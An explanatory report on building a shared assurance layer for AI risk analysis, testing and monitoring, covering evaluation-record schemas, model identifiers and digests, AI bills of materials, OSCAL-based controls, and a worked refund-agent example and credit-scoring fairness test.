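# Interoperable tools for AI risk analysis, validation and in-operation control: what a shared assurance layer must provide

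## What the tools do and where they fail to connect

AI assurance is the work of establishing whether an AI system is fit for a given job and giving other people grounds to believe the answer. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) describes it as a way to measure, evaluate and communicate how trustworthy a system is. An organisation that deploys AI usually splits the work into three activities: analysing the system's risks, testing it, and monitoring it in use and stepping in when something goes wrong. Each activity has its own software, often from a different vendor, and the software for one rarely reads the records of another.

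An assurance layer is the set of shared identifiers, record formats, interfaces and rules that would let separate risk, testing and monitoring tools use one another's output. It would connect them into a toolchain, in which each tool works from what the previous one produced. Without it, people transfer results by hand in documents and spreadsheets.

### Three activities and what passes between them

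Risk analysis means working out what could go wrong with a system, how likely and serious it is, and what the operator will do about it. Validation means testing whether the system is fit for its intended use. In-operation control means monitoring the system in use and intervening when it crosses a limit.

| Activity | Takes in | Puts out | What the next activity needs from it |
|---|---|---|---|
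| Risk analysis | A description of the system and its intended use; laws and internal policies; past incidents | Risks, each with a limit and a planned response | The limit, and an exact definition of what counts as a breach |
| Validation | The limit and its definition; one exact version of the system; test cases | Results and the conditions under which they hold | The version that passed, its score as a baseline, and the conditions the test covered |
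| In-operation control | The tested version, baseline and limits; live logs | Alerts, interventions, incident records | Incidents, tied to the risk and the version they concern |

Safety engineers have long worked with the link between the first two rows. *End-to-End Trustworthy AI Engineering Lifecycle for Critical Systems*, a white paper from the French defence and aerospace company Thales, describes a lifecycle in which safety objectives can cap the worst error an algorithm may make, and the cap becomes a performance requirement. Thales adds that engineers can establish validity only for the intended use, so a description of the operating conditions has to accompany a passing test result.

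Monitoring is necessary because tests happen in controlled settings, and a language model can respond differently to the same input. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for NIST, the US standards institute, draws on three workshops and 87 papers to describe the problems practitioners face in monitoring. According to the report, findings from live use can feed back into design and pre-release testing, but workshop participants described a less orderly process. Some asked whether anyone had established performance baselines at all, others wanted thresholds that would trigger a review, and one said it was unclear what the plan was once a monitor had found an anomaly.

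Lupo, Vo and Locke (2026), in *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)*, described assurance as a loop. A regulation leads to a claim about the system, the claim to risks and policies, and these to controls. (A control here is an assurance check: a requirement with a test and an acceptance rule.) The controls produce evidence, which auditors examine before reporting their findings to the people who govern the system. Lupo and colleagues compared thirteen audit and assurance frameworks against this model and found that they relied on documents and periodic reviews and lacked the automation that continuous monitoring needs. The ranking deserves some caution because they derived the scoring rubric from their own model, and their own framework reached the rubric's "posture-ready" level. They also observed that organisations rarely link logs to governance claims, and this observation does not depend on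 the rubric.

Those links are hard to build because the market is divided. *Traccia* (2026), a proposal for a governance platform, sorts existing products into evaluation platforms, experiment trackers from older machine-learning practice, and observability systems that grew out of cloud computing. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (2026) describes much the same split inside a single running system, where the machine-learning framework logs the model's inference, the policy engine logs which rules it applied, and the infrastructure logs its own health. No single log therefore fully records how the system reached a decision. Governance frameworks prescribe what to record but supply no data model for recording it.

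According to *The AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator* (2026), a design for supervised regulatory testing, no single tool covers every dimension on which a regulator may require evidence. Buying a single product therefore would not avoid the problem of connecting tools.

### Records that parse and records that agree

A schema formally describes the fields a record may contain and the values they may take. If two tools follow the same schema, each can parse the other's files, which is called syntactic interoperability. Semantic interoperability also requires both tools to interpret a record the same way.

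An evaluation harness is software that runs a model or agent on a test and scores the outcome. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu et al., 2026) presents a shared schema for these results and counts 31 reporting formats in the data collected. The major harnesses write mutually incompatible files, and they can also give the same model different scores on the same benchmark. Converters can handle the incompatible files, but they can't recover what a score means if the record leaves it out. The paper gives the example of a record that holds only a model's name, a test's name and a score of 0.31. If the test measures toxic output, 0.31 is a good score, because lower is better. If it measures the share of programming tasks solved at the first attempt, 0.31 is poor. A dashboard that ranks every score from high to low will get one of these tests backwards without showing an error.

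The proposed remedy is to add fields for the score's direction, type and range, so that the score can be interpreted from the record alone. This works for numbers, but less well where the two sides understand a word differently, as the refund example below shows.

### One edited prompt

In an invented example, a retailer runs a customer-service agent with four parts: a language model hosted by an outside provider, a system prompt (the standing instructions that precede every conversation), a refund tool that the model can call to pay money out, and the retailer's written refund policy. A refund is unauthorised if the policy does not allow it. The retailer, as operator, accepts unauthorised refunds in at most 1% of test cases.

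Customers have complained that the agent passes them to staff too often, so a support manager adds a sentence to the system prompt telling the agent to settle complaints in the first conversation wherever it can. The model, the tool and the policy do not change.

The prompt is stored in a code repository and the risk register in a governance product. The register's entry for "refund agent" has no version attached, so the person who owns the refund risk gets no notice that the prompt edit has changed the system under analysis. Nobody asks whether an agent told to settle complaints quickly will pay out more readily.

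Suppose a careful engineer reruns the refund test anyway. She copies the "1%" limit from the register into the harness, but not the register's definition of an unauthorised refund, which is written in prose. Her scoring script counts only refunds above the policy's maximum amount. It finds 4 in 500 cases, or 0.8%, and the test passes. The policy also forbids refunds after the return period has ended, and the agent made another 11 of those. Under the register's definition, the count is 15 in 500, or 3%, which is three times the limit. Machine-readable formats for such checks exist, including OSCAL for security requirements, but the retailer uses none.

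The harness then writes a result file that records the name of the hosted model, the date and the score, but not the prompt. Two days later, the manager rewords the new sentence. The release approver looks up the refund test, finds a pass and approves the second edit, although only the first was tested. A digest of the prompt file (a short fingerprint computed from its contents), stored with the result, would have shown that the prompt had changed since the test.

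In production, the monitoring service logs the amount and time of each call to the refund tool, but it has neither the limit nor the definition. Its only refund alert fires when the total paid in a day reaches a level somebody chose from last year's sales. Copying the 1% across would not have been enough, because the engineer filled the test set with awkward cases, and 1% of those is not equivalent to 1% of ordinary conversations. Somebody has to decide how to convert the test figure into one for ordinary conversations, and record that decision where the monitoring tool can use it.

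Three weeks later, an accountant notices refunds on long-expired orders. The logs record which refunds the agent made but not which version of the prompt it was using. An engineer removes the sentence and closes the ticket. The risk register still lists the refund risk as tested and within its limit, and the next person to edit the prompt will start from that entry.

No tool malfunctioned in this story. Most of the losses would have been easy to prevent on the day but are difficult or impossible to repair afterwards. *Soei* (2026), a design for recording the work of software-writing agents, is based on the same point, that governance evidence has to exist at the time of the action because an auditor cannot later reconstruct history that nobody captured. On the organisational side, Srivastava and Sah (2026) argue in *The AI Evaluability Gap* that model-risk, operations and business teams each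 instrument the same system for their own purposes, so they duplicate work and nobody has a complete view. They argue from experience and present no measurements, but their account matches what participants said about fragmented logging at the NIST workshops.

### Who is asking for a shared layer

*The Missing Layer*, an essay in the newsletter fathomai, sets out the commercial case, based on interviews with executives in healthcare, property, payroll and AI evaluation. Companies that deploy AI are held responsible for its failures but have no recognised way to show regulators or insurers that they took care. Assurance firms cannot grow because demand comes in unpredictable bursts and follows no standard. Insurers lack the kind of third-party data they use to price other risks. According to fathomai, serious assurance work is being done, but other organisations cannot share it or rely on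 it. The essay is advocacy based on a small number of interviews, and it does not estimate the cost of this fragmentation.

Engineers have a narrower request. One participant in Rao and colleagues' workshops called for "cross-provider standardization" through an abstraction layer for security and monitoring. Although this was a single remark, complaints about missing standards are common in the literature they reviewed. Outside assessors also have reason to want better records, since the UK government found that the firms they examine often have no established practice for storing information about their systems.

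Policy writers focus on the cost of complying with several regimes separately. Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose a machine-readable risk manifest that a system would carry from one jurisdiction to the next, with each regulator applying its own thresholds to the same file. They expect small firms to gain most, because separate paperwork for each regime burdens them most. They model the manifest on the software bill of materials, an inventory of a program's components that spread in the United States through an executive order and government purchasing rules. Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Gaps in AI Interoperability*, want shared reference models for assurance and mutual recognition of certificates, and warn that fragmented systems will lead to technological lock-in. One of its four authors works for a company that sells AI assessments and insurance,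 so he is well informed but also has a stake in the outcome.

NIST has warned that developers of AI agents may face a fragmented ecosystem. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists the US government's response: industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity. The initiative mostly concerns agents that must work with one another and with outside data, so it would help identify the refund agent but would help much less with carrying its test results to a risk register.

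### The case for waiting

The opposing view is that common formats will fix immature methods in place if they come too early. Apollo Research's *We need a Science of Evals* argues that in most fields, rigorous standards grow out of earlier exploratory research. AI evaluation looks to be at an early stage of that process. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) says the field has "virtually no established standards of best practice", and *DEMM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for governance evidence from running agents, reports that no taxonomy of runtime governance is generally accepted. The UK government declined to back certification of assurance processes for now, partly because a certificate might imply a consensus that does not exist and would make methods harder to update. Rao and colleagues quote a forecast that standards written today are unlikely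 to suffice in a year.

A second worry is that a shared standard will favor large companies, which can absorb the cost of schemas and audits. A standard tied to their tools can also keep smaller rivals out. Wasi and colleagues answer that incompatible rules already cost small firms more, and that a modular, versioned standard can change with the technology. They propose that a standards body issue major versions every few years, with faster extensions for particular fields. That schedule is hard to reconcile with a one-year forecast, and neither side of the argument about small firms is supported by figures.

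The strength of the objection depends on what the format fixes. The manifest proposed by Wasi and colleagues would require at least two fairness metrics and the energy use per task for every system. The retailer would have to supply both, though neither bears on its refund risk. *Every Eval Ever* is more permissive: few fields are compulsory, testers describe whatever metric they used, and conflicting results can both be recorded. Such a format doesn't commit anyone to a method, but it still influences testers a little, because information without its own field tends to end up in free text. *Every Eval Ever* also acknowledges that it only partly supports tests of several agents working together. On balance, there is a strong case for waiting to set common metrics and thresholds, but a weak case for waiting to agree on how to state which version somebody tested, under which definition and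 for which risk, because those facts will matter whichever methods are eventually adopted.

### What shared records cannot repair

A shared layer can carry evidence from one tool to the next, link it to the right version and risk, and check that it is complete and unaltered, but this does not establish the quality of the test. Wasi and colleagues distinguish integrity from truthfulness, noting that a cryptographic signature shows that nobody changed a score after signing, but not whether the tester chose a representative set of cases. *AIREP* (2026), a protocol for recording single decisions of a running system, makes the same distinction between a record's provenance and its truth.

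Evaluations often go wrong before there is any record to sign. According to *Ontology-Based Contextual AI Evaluations (OB-CAIE) Methodology* (2026), many never state clearly what they are testing. The literature review in *Evaluation Cards* (2026) suggests that researchers underrate this problem, since the recommendations it surveyed dealt much less often with how to carry out an evaluation well than with disclosure. A common format can improve disclosure, but it doesn't fix a poorly conducted evaluation.

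Srivastava and Sah give the example of two hospitals that use the same diagnostic model and both report 94% accuracy. One introduced it through a randomised rollout, logs when clinicians overrule it, and watches for drift. The other has only the accuracy figure. Shared records would let an outsider see at once that only the first hospital can defend its decision, but they would not give the second hospital a comparison group.

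Even if every handover were fixed, the retailer could still be in the second hospital's position. Suppose the harness now uses the register's definition, the result names the exact prompt, and 4 of 500 refunds are unauthorised. The standard 95% interval for that result includes a true rate of about 2%, so the agent may be over its limit even on cases like those in the test. And if staff wrote all 500 cases as honest customers with genuine receipts, the score doesn't measure how the agent handles a customer who lies about a delivery. The program that decides on release would still approve the new prompt, because every field would be filled in correctly. The layer can, however, link the first fraudulent refund to that test set, where the next analyst will find that no case involved a dishonest customer.

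## Naming the system and listing its parts

A test result is useful only if a reader can tell which system produced it. The retailer kept the name "refund agent" through both prompt edits, so the name doesn't show which version was tested. Tools can link a risk entry, a test score and an alert only if all three carry the same identifier, and that identifier has to change whenever the system changes.

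An AI system has many parts that can change independently. The weights, which are the numbers a model learned in training, are the obvious part to name, along with the maker's version label. Behaviour also depends on the prompts, the tools the model can call, and any retrieval data, meaning documents the system looks up while answering. Safeguards such as filters can turn an answer into a refusal. The serving software that runs the model can also affect behaviour, for instance by storing the weights at lower precision to save memory (quantisation). The list also includes the deployment context, meaning who uses the system, through which channel and for what. A change to any of these can make an old test result wrong, and different teams or companies often control them.

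### One model, several names

Different sources use different names for the same model. *Evaluation Cards*, which pools published test results, gives the example of a model that appears as gpt-4, gpt-4-0613 and OpenAI GPT-4. A program that compares names character by character would treat these as three models and split the scores among them.

The project keeps a table of aliases that links each spelling to one standard identifier. A lookup first searches the table for the exact string. If that fails, it compares the names again, ignoring case and separators such as hyphens, and then strips any suffix that appears on a short list. If nothing matches, it keeps the original string and flags it for a person to review. The developers kept the suffix list short because a longer one would merge different models.

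They then checked the matches by hand for 200 randomly chosen names of each type. Accuracy was 98.3% for models, 86.7% for metrics and 77.4% for benchmarks. None of these percentages gives a whole number of cases out of 200, so the scoring must have dropped or weighted some. A usable result needs all three names right. If the errors were independent, that would happen about 66% of the time, though common names are probably easier to match than rare ones. The developers had also refined their rules on the same collection they sampled from, so accuracy would probably be lower on names from a new source.

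Even a correct match can discard information that an assurance tool needs. The lookup files gpt-4o-2024-11-20 under gpt-4o but keeps the date in a separate field, so readers can compare model families or identify the exact snapshot. However, it merges quantised versions with the original. In one worked example, the source record shows that a model ran on SGLang, a serving program, but the row shown to the reader omits this. These losses are acceptable for a leaderboard, but for a release decision, the quantised version is a different system until somebody has tested it.

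### Digests

Tools can identify any part that exists as a file by its digest instead of its name. A hash function, commonly SHA-256, computes the digest from the file's bytes. SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number, usually written as 64 characters. The same bytes give the same digest on every computer, while changing one comma gives a completely different digest. The function's design also makes it infeasible to find a second file with the same digest. Two tools that have never exchanged data can therefore confirm that they hold the same prompt by comparing digests.

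Different digests are less informative because they show that something changed, but not whether the change matters. Correcting a typo in a prompt produces a new digest, and so does adding an instruction to approve every refund or saving the same prompt with different line endings. When digests differ, people need to look at what changed.

An organisation that trains its own model can collect digests during training. Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable*, built software that a developer wraps around a training script. While the script runs, it computes SHA-256 digests of the input data and the finished weights, and lists the installed packages. They tried the software on a credit-scoring model and a medical-imaging system.

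OWASP CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM*, first issued in March 2026, identifies a published model by a package URL followed by a commit hash. The package URL is a standard way to write a package's location, and the commit hash identifies one saved state of the repository. One example, for a model on the public model-sharing site Hugging Face, begins `pkg:huggingface/Qwen/Qwen-7B@ef3c5c9`. The guide notes that the version may also be a tag or a branch, which is weaker because the owner can move a branch to new content without renaming it. A commit hash covers the whole repository, so it doesn't identify a single file within it. One repository in the guide's examples holds four quantised versions of the same model, and the guide lists each file as a separate component.

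### Two formats for the list

A digest identifies a part, but somebody still has to establish which parts the system has. For ordinary software, a bill of materials lists them. The two widely used formats, SPDX from the Linux Foundation and CycloneDX from the security foundation OWASP, have both added fields for AI.

SPDX 3.0 has a core and optional profiles. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) describes its AI and Dataset profiles, and nd-crane's *SPDX 3.0 AI Package*, an independent summary, shows which fields are required. CycloneDX has covered models since version 1.5.

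| | SPDX 3.0 | CycloneDX |
|---|---|---|
| How a model appears | As an "AI package" | As a component of type "machine-learning-model" |
| Identity | Supplier, download location, version, purpose and release time, all compulsory | Package URL with commit hash, as good practice |
| Documentation | Architecture, training, evaluation metrics, limitations, safety risk, degree of autonomy | Model card: architecture, benchmarks, limitations, ethics, fairness, environmental cost |
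| Datasets | Own profile: origin, size, preprocessing, biases, sensitive data | Data components: sources, selection, preprocessing |
| Online services | A Services profile | Services as one kind of inventory item |

SPDX's *AI* profile also requires exactly one concluded licence for every AI package. The compulsory fields in the table do not include a digest of the weights, so a valid SPDX file can state a model's legal terms without specifying which file they apply to.

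*AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (2025) compared the formats with a list of security-relevant facts about language models. It found that, as of October 2025, SPDX 3.0 handled identity and licensing well and CycloneDX 1.6 still centred on software components. Neither had dedicated fields for quantisation, for adapters (small sets of extra weights that modify a model) or for the integrity of the tokenizer, which splits text into the units a model reads. The CycloneDX guide has since closed part of this gap with advice on quantised files, and CycloneDX reserves property names for tokenizers and prompts. However, a property is only a name with a value, and a tool that does not recognise the name will probably skip it.

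The same difficulty affects custom extensions. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) adds a field to CycloneDX 1.5 for the SHA-256 digest of the model file. The digest is the right fact to record, but another organisation's tool must be built to look for it in that field. *TAIBOM* (2025) argues that neither format's AI extension ties a component cryptographically to its description, and proposes signed statements to do so.

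### What conversion loses

Evidence from ordinary software suggests that an organisation may not be able to rely on picking one format and converting when a partner uses the other. *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (2026) examined tools that write both formats and found that three of them, gh-sbom, ort and syft, could produce inconsistent lists for the same project when they switched. Some of the inconsistency comes from the formats: SPDX has a section for individual files and CycloneDX does not, so file entries have to be recorded as something else or dropped. The tools also contribute to it. For example, gh-sbom draws on different data sources for the two formats. The consistency score for Java licences in gh-sbom and ort was 0% in SPDX and 31% in CycloneDX.

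Tools that share a format can still be incompatible. *SBOMproof* (2025) tested SPDX lists of software components and found that vulnerability scanners missed problems because each list-making tool arranged the same facts differently. Translating between these arrangements brought the scanners' counts much closer together, but it could not restore facts the original tool had left out, such as the operating-system distribution, which Microsoft's tool omits.

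Nobody seems to have measured the corresponding loss for AI fields, but the field lists suggest where it would occur. SPDX has a field for a system's autonomy. CycloneDX's model card has headings for limitations, ethics and fairness but none for autonomy, so a converter would have to put the value in a custom property or drop it. A shared layer would therefore do better to define a small set of identity facts, and exactly where each goes in each format, than to rely on general conversion.

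### What governments ask for

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (May 2026) published *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements*, a voluntary list of 50 elements in seven clusters. One cluster describes the list itself, and the others cover the whole system, its models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance indicators. The elements include digests for models and datasets, the flow of data between components, and the outside services the system calls.

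The system prompt has no element of its own. An author could list it under "system components", which covers databases, tools and other software, but is not instructed to. The group also considered an element for a system's autonomy, which would be directly relevant to an agent that can pay out money, but left it out partly because jurisdictions may treat autonomy differently.

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, issued *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* with 17 partner organisations in July 2026. The document covers all software. It adds a digest for each component to the 2021 requirements and expects a new list for every new software version. It adds no AI elements and refers readers to the G7 document. It also lets an SBOM leave out files that are not code, though it may include security-relevant ones such as configuration files. Because a system prompt is a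 text file, the retailer could follow CISA's guidance and still omit the one part whose edit caused the bad refunds.

### What generated lists contain

Tools can generate these lists automatically, at least for public models. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) ran OWASP's generator on all 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads. The generator writes a CycloneDX file for each model, scores it out of 100 for the share of expected fields it contains, and deducts points when important ones are missing. The mean score was 54.3 and the highest was 68.7.

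| Field | Share of lists that contain it |
|---|---|
| Fields the format requires | 100% |
| Licence | 73.1% |
| Datasets | 39.4% |
| Technical limitations | 16.7% |
| Safety-risk assessment | 9.8% |
| Intended use | 0% |
| A description of any kind | 99.99% |
| A meaningful description | 0.2% |

The last two rows show that almost every list has a description, but only 211 have one that isn't a placeholder. A release gate (the program that decides from the evidence whether a version may be released) would accept nearly all the lists if it only checked that the description field was present.

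The extreme values probably reflect the generator more than the people who publish models. Intended use is a standard topic in model documentation, so a count of zero in almost 98,000 attempts suggests that the tool does not extract it. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the extraction logic may affect which fields appear. The perfect score for required fields is no more informative about publishers, because these fields include the format's name and a serial number, which the generator can supply itself. The middle rows are better evidence about publishers, since the generator can find datasets and limitations when the documentation includes them.

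None of the tabulated fields is a digest of the model file. A list could therefore score well without identifying which weights it describes, unless its package URL includes a commit hash.

### Models behind an interface

The retailer can't generate such a list for its most important part, because the provider holds the weights and the retailer only sends and receives text. Under both the G7 document and CISA's, an author in this position marks the digest as unknown. CISA also wants authors to distinguish information they don't have from information they are withholding. "Unknown" is correct for the retailer, but if the provider published its own list for the same model without a digest, the entry should read "withheld", because the provider has the weights and could compute one. A buyer would then know to ask the provider for it.

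The retailer does have two names for the model. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, an attribute list from an open standard for recording how software runs, has one field for the model a program requests and another for the model that generated the response. Its examples are gpt-4 and gpt-4-0613. A short name like gpt-4 can be an alias, which the provider may later point at a newer snapshot. The requested name stays the same after that switch, so a harness has to save the returned name too for its records to show the change. Requesting the dated snapshot from the start is safer, if the provider offers one.

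The returned name is still a label that the provider chooses. It could stay the same if the provider quantised the weights, updated its serving software, tightened a safety filter or placed a hidden instruction ahead of the retailer's prompt. Any of these might change how readily the agent pays refunds, and neither name would show that anything had changed. This also makes it hard for outsiders to tell how often providers make such changes.

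OpenTelemetry warns that logging software identifies the provider from the information available to it and may record the wrong one, because many companies accept requests in OpenAI's format and some pass them on to other companies' models. It suggests also checking the two model names and the server's address.

A provider could fix much of this without releasing its weights. It could compute a digest over everything that affects a response, including the weights, serving software, filters and hidden instructions, and return it with each answer. The retailer would have no file to check the digest against, so it would have to trust the provider to compute it honestly, but it would see when something had changed. CISA objects that frequent lists for online services could overwhelm both sides, but a single short value with each response would add little traffic.

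### The refund agent's list of parts

The retailer's four-part description of its agent is too coarse to identify it. A list detailed enough to do so has eleven entries.

| Part | What the list records | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Nothing | Unknown |
| Model version | Dated name requested, name returned | Named only |
| Provider's serving software, filters and hidden instructions | Nothing | Unknown |
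| System prompt | Digest of the prompt file | Fingerprinted |
| Model settings, such as randomness and answer length | Digest of the settings file | Fingerprinted |
| Code that passes messages between model and tool | Commit hash | Fingerprinted |
| Refund tool | Digests of its code and of the description the model reads | Fingerprinted |
| Payment service behind the tool | Company and interface version | Named only |
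| Refund policy | Digest of the document the agent looks up | Fingerprinted |
| Customer orders | Database name and structure version | Named only |
| Deployment context | Web chat, retail customers, no staff approval of refunds | Named only |

The customer orders are deliberately "named only" because the database changes with every sale, so a digest of it would be out of date within minutes. For a test, the engineer can work from a frozen copy, and she should compute a digest of that copy and store it with the result.

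The retailer can now give the whole system one identifier by writing the entries in a fixed order and computing a digest of the list. It has to leave out the list's timestamp and serial number, or the identifier will change each time a tool regenerates the file. Editing any fingerprinted part, including the prompt, changes the identifier.

The identifier covers only what the list records. If the provider quantises the model but keeps its name, the two "unknown" entries will not change, and neither will the identifier.

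## Writing down risks, checks and thresholds so that other tools can read them

The retailer's new identifier shows which version of the refund agent was tested, but not why it was tested or what score would have been good enough. The risk register recorded those facts as prose, and the engineer who copied the 1% limit into her test did not copy its definition. A test program can use the reasoning in the register only if the register stores it in separate, linked fields.

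### From policy to result

Cilla Ugarte and colleagues, whose software computes digests during training, also propose linking each check to the reason for it. The hypothetical refund agent would need eight linked items.

| Item | Refund agent |
|---|---|
| Policy | Pay refunds only where the written refund policy allows them |
| Objective | Settle complaints in the chat without paying out wrongly |
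| Risk | The agent pays a refund that the policy forbids |
| Treatment | Give the model the policy text, and test each new version before release |
| Check | Unauthorised-refund test |
| Metric | Share of test cases with an unauthorised refund |
| Threshold | 1% |
| Result | 15 in 500, or 3% |

A program must be able to follow these links in both directions. It follows them up from a failed result to the risk, and then to the risk's owner. If the retailer shortens its return period from 30 days to 14, the program follows the links down from the policy to find every check that is still written for 30 days.

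In Cilla Ugarte and colleagues' example, a fairness ratio of 0.65 is below its threshold of 0.80. The links lead from this result to a treatment (reweighting the training data), a risk (gender discrimination in credit approval), an objective (non-discriminatory credit decisions) and finally the four-fifths rule. Under that rule, which comes from US hiring guidelines, regulators generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's as evidence of discrimination.

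In their sample file, the risk has the ID R-042. That ID is enough within one company, but another company's register may also have an R-042, so a file shared outside the company must also name the register.

### One harm under several headings

Many organisations take the categories in their risk register from a published list, but these lists divide the same harms differently. The 2025 edition of OWASP's top ten for language-model applications sorts risks mostly by weaknesses in the application. A wrongly issued refund could belong under "excessive agency", where an agent can do more than its task requires, or under "prompt injection", where someone's text overrides the agent's instructions. NIST's 2024 profile for generative AI has no heading for excessive agency. Under that profile, the same refund might count as "confabulation" if the model made up an exception to the policy, or as "information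 security" if a customer manipulated the model. The retailer would have to reread a year's incidents to convert its counts from one list to the other.

Governance frameworks also overlap without matching one to one. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues matched the EU AI Act to ISO/IEC 42001, the international management-system standard for AI, and to NIST's risk framework. They matched the Act's separate articles on technical documentation and logging to the same ISO clause and the same NIST entry. A tool can therefore convert a record from the Act to ISO, but when converting back it can't tell which article the record came from. Their table also matches human oversight to Govern 6.3, which doesn't exist in NIST's framework because that category stops at 6.2, so software using the table would point to a missing entry.

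IBM's AI Atlas Nexus is open-source software that links entries in different risk lists to one another. A separate program writes a description of each benchmark and uses Atlas Nexus to label it with risks. *Evaluation Cards* displays these labels unchanged. The labels would let the retailer search for benchmarks that concern prompt injection instead of guessing at their names, but readers would also see any labels that were wrong.

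Even correct labels align only the names of categories. Where two categories partly overlap, a mapping can only mark one as broader or the two as related, and somebody still has to decide where a given case belongs. A label also can't show whether a benchmark's conversations resemble refund requests, or what failure rate the retailer should accept.

### OSCAL

Security engineers already have a shared format for checks, the Open Security Controls Assessment Language (OSCAL). NIST developed it to turn security requirements and the evidence for them into files that programs can read. FedRAMP, the US government's approval programme for cloud services, requires it. OSCAL files can use common text formats (JSON, XML or YAML), so engineers can store them beside the code and track changes. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues list six types of OSCAL document.

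| Document | Contents | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Catalog | A library of checks | Every check the retailer might apply to any AI system |
| Profile | The checks selected for one kind of system | Those for agents that can pay out money |
| Component definition | How a part or tool implements certain checks | How the refund tool enforces the maximum amount |
| Assessment plan | What to test, when, and against which criteria | The 500-case test and its limit |
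| Assessment results | Outcomes, values and times | 15 in 500, failed |
| Plan of action and milestones | Repairs still to do after a failure | Remove the new sentence and retest |

OSCAL also has a system security plan, which their list leaves out. It describes how a particular system meets its requirements, so it would be a natural place to refer to the agent's list of parts.

### Sixteen properties for AI

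OSCAL lets an author attach named properties to a requirement. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues define 16 of these properties for AI, which fall into five groups by purpose.

| Purpose | Properties |
|---|---|
| What to measure, and the limit | `metric_key`, `operator`, `threshold`, `target_type` (system, dataset or model) |
| When and how to measure it | `lifecycle_phase`, `evaluation_method`, `evaluation_window` |
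| How serious a failure is, and what follows | `severity`, `enforcement_mode` (monitor, warn or block) |
| Which decision the check serves | `policy_id`, `objective_id`, `risk_id`, `treatment_id` |
| Why the limit is defensible | `threshold_justification`, `risk_acceptance_criteria`, `stakeholder_consultation_ref` |

The last group of properties is the most unusual because it requires the author to name a source for the number, such as a guideline or a record of the people consulted. Risk registers often contain round numbers whose origin has been forgotten. When the source is named, a reader can disagree with the choice. The sample file justifies its 0.80 by the four-fifths rule, for example, and an auditor might well ask why a US hiring rule should set the limit for European credit.

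None of the 16 properties records how to calculate the metric. `metric_key` holds a name, such as "disparate_impact", which the software looks up in its own library of 104 functions. The policy file doesn't specify the formula or which outcome counts as favourable.

### The credit-scoring test

Cilla Ugarte and colleagues tried the format on the German Credit dataset, which has 1,000 loan records, each with 20 features and a label of good or bad credit. They trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical model for predicting one of two outcomes. The policy file contained five checks, three on the data before training and two on the trained model's predictions.

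| Stage | Check | Value | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Class imbalance | 0.429 | above 0.20 | Pass |
| Before training | Gender disparate impact | 0.818 | above 0.80 | Pass |
| Before training | Age disparate impact | 0.286 | above 0.50 | Fail |
| After training | Accuracy | 0.795 | at least 0.70 | Pass |
| After training | Gender demographic parity difference | 0.012 | below 0.10 | Pass |

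Disparate impact is a ratio between groups' rates of some outcome, and demographic parity difference is the gap between the groups' rates of positive predictions.

When the age check failed, the software wrote a risk into the results file with the metric, its value, the threshold and the operator. It also opened an item in the plan of action and linked it to that risk. An assurance layer should work this way, because a failed check becomes an open task without anyone retyping it.

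To reduce gender bias, the researchers gave each record a weight of P(g) × P(y) / P(g,y), where g is the person's group and y the outcome. The numerator is how common that combination of group and outcome would be if the two were unrelated, and the denominator is how common it actually is. Under-represented combinations therefore count for more in training. The researchers did not reweight for age, so the age item stayed open for a later round.

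The thresholds for the trained model are lenient. A model that approved everybody would pass both checks, because it would be 70% accurate on the full dataset (700 of the 1,000 records are good credits) and would approve men and women at the same rate. Accuracy also ignores which mistakes the model makes, which would matter to a bank. The cost table supplied with the data treats approving a bad borrower as five times worse than refusing a good one.

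### Two values for one gender check

The results table gives gender disparate impact as 0.818, which is above the threshold. In their discussion of the same run, Cilla Ugarte and colleagues report 0.787, which is below it, and do not explain the difference. The counts Hofmann (2014) published in *credit-g* are enough to reproduce both numbers. The dataset stores sex and marital status in one column, with four values in use.

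| Value in the column | Good credit | Bad credit | Share good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divorced or separated men | 30 | 20 | 60.0% |
| Women who are not single | 201 | 109 | 64.8% |
| Married or widowed men | 67 | 25 | 72.8% |
| Single men | 402 | 146 | 73.4% |

Dividing the lowest share, for divorced men, by the highest, for single men, gives 0.818, so the gender check passed by comparing men with other men. *Full Lifecycle*, a walkthrough of the same test by Cilla Ugarte's company, Venturalitica, makes this explanation very likely because its code assigns the whole column to the name "gender" and prints 0.818.

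The 0.787 comes from merging the three groups of men. The paper's "positive rate" is the share with bad credit, which is 35.16% for women (109 of 310) and 27.68% for men (191 of 690). Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives 0.787. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021) treats good credit as the positive outcome, which makes the ratio of the women's rate to the men's 0.897, and that passes comfortably.

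The column's labels are also wrong. According to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), the value labelled as women also covers single men, and fairness researchers kept extracting sex from the column for years after a correction appeared. The corrected version of the data, UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), includes a warning that nobody can recover sex from the column. So none of the three ratios measures the difference between women and men.

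The results file still passed validation against NIST's schema, because validation can check that the value field contains a number but cannot detect that the number came from comparing the wrong people.

The failed age check may have a similar flaw. The walkthrough uses age in years, which takes 53 different values in this dataset. If the software again divides the lowest group's rate by the highest group's, it is comparing single years of age, which average about 19 borrowers each and have far fewer at the extremes. The reported 0.286 is two sevenths to three decimal places, a ratio typical of very small groups. If so, the failure is weak evidence that age matters to credit.

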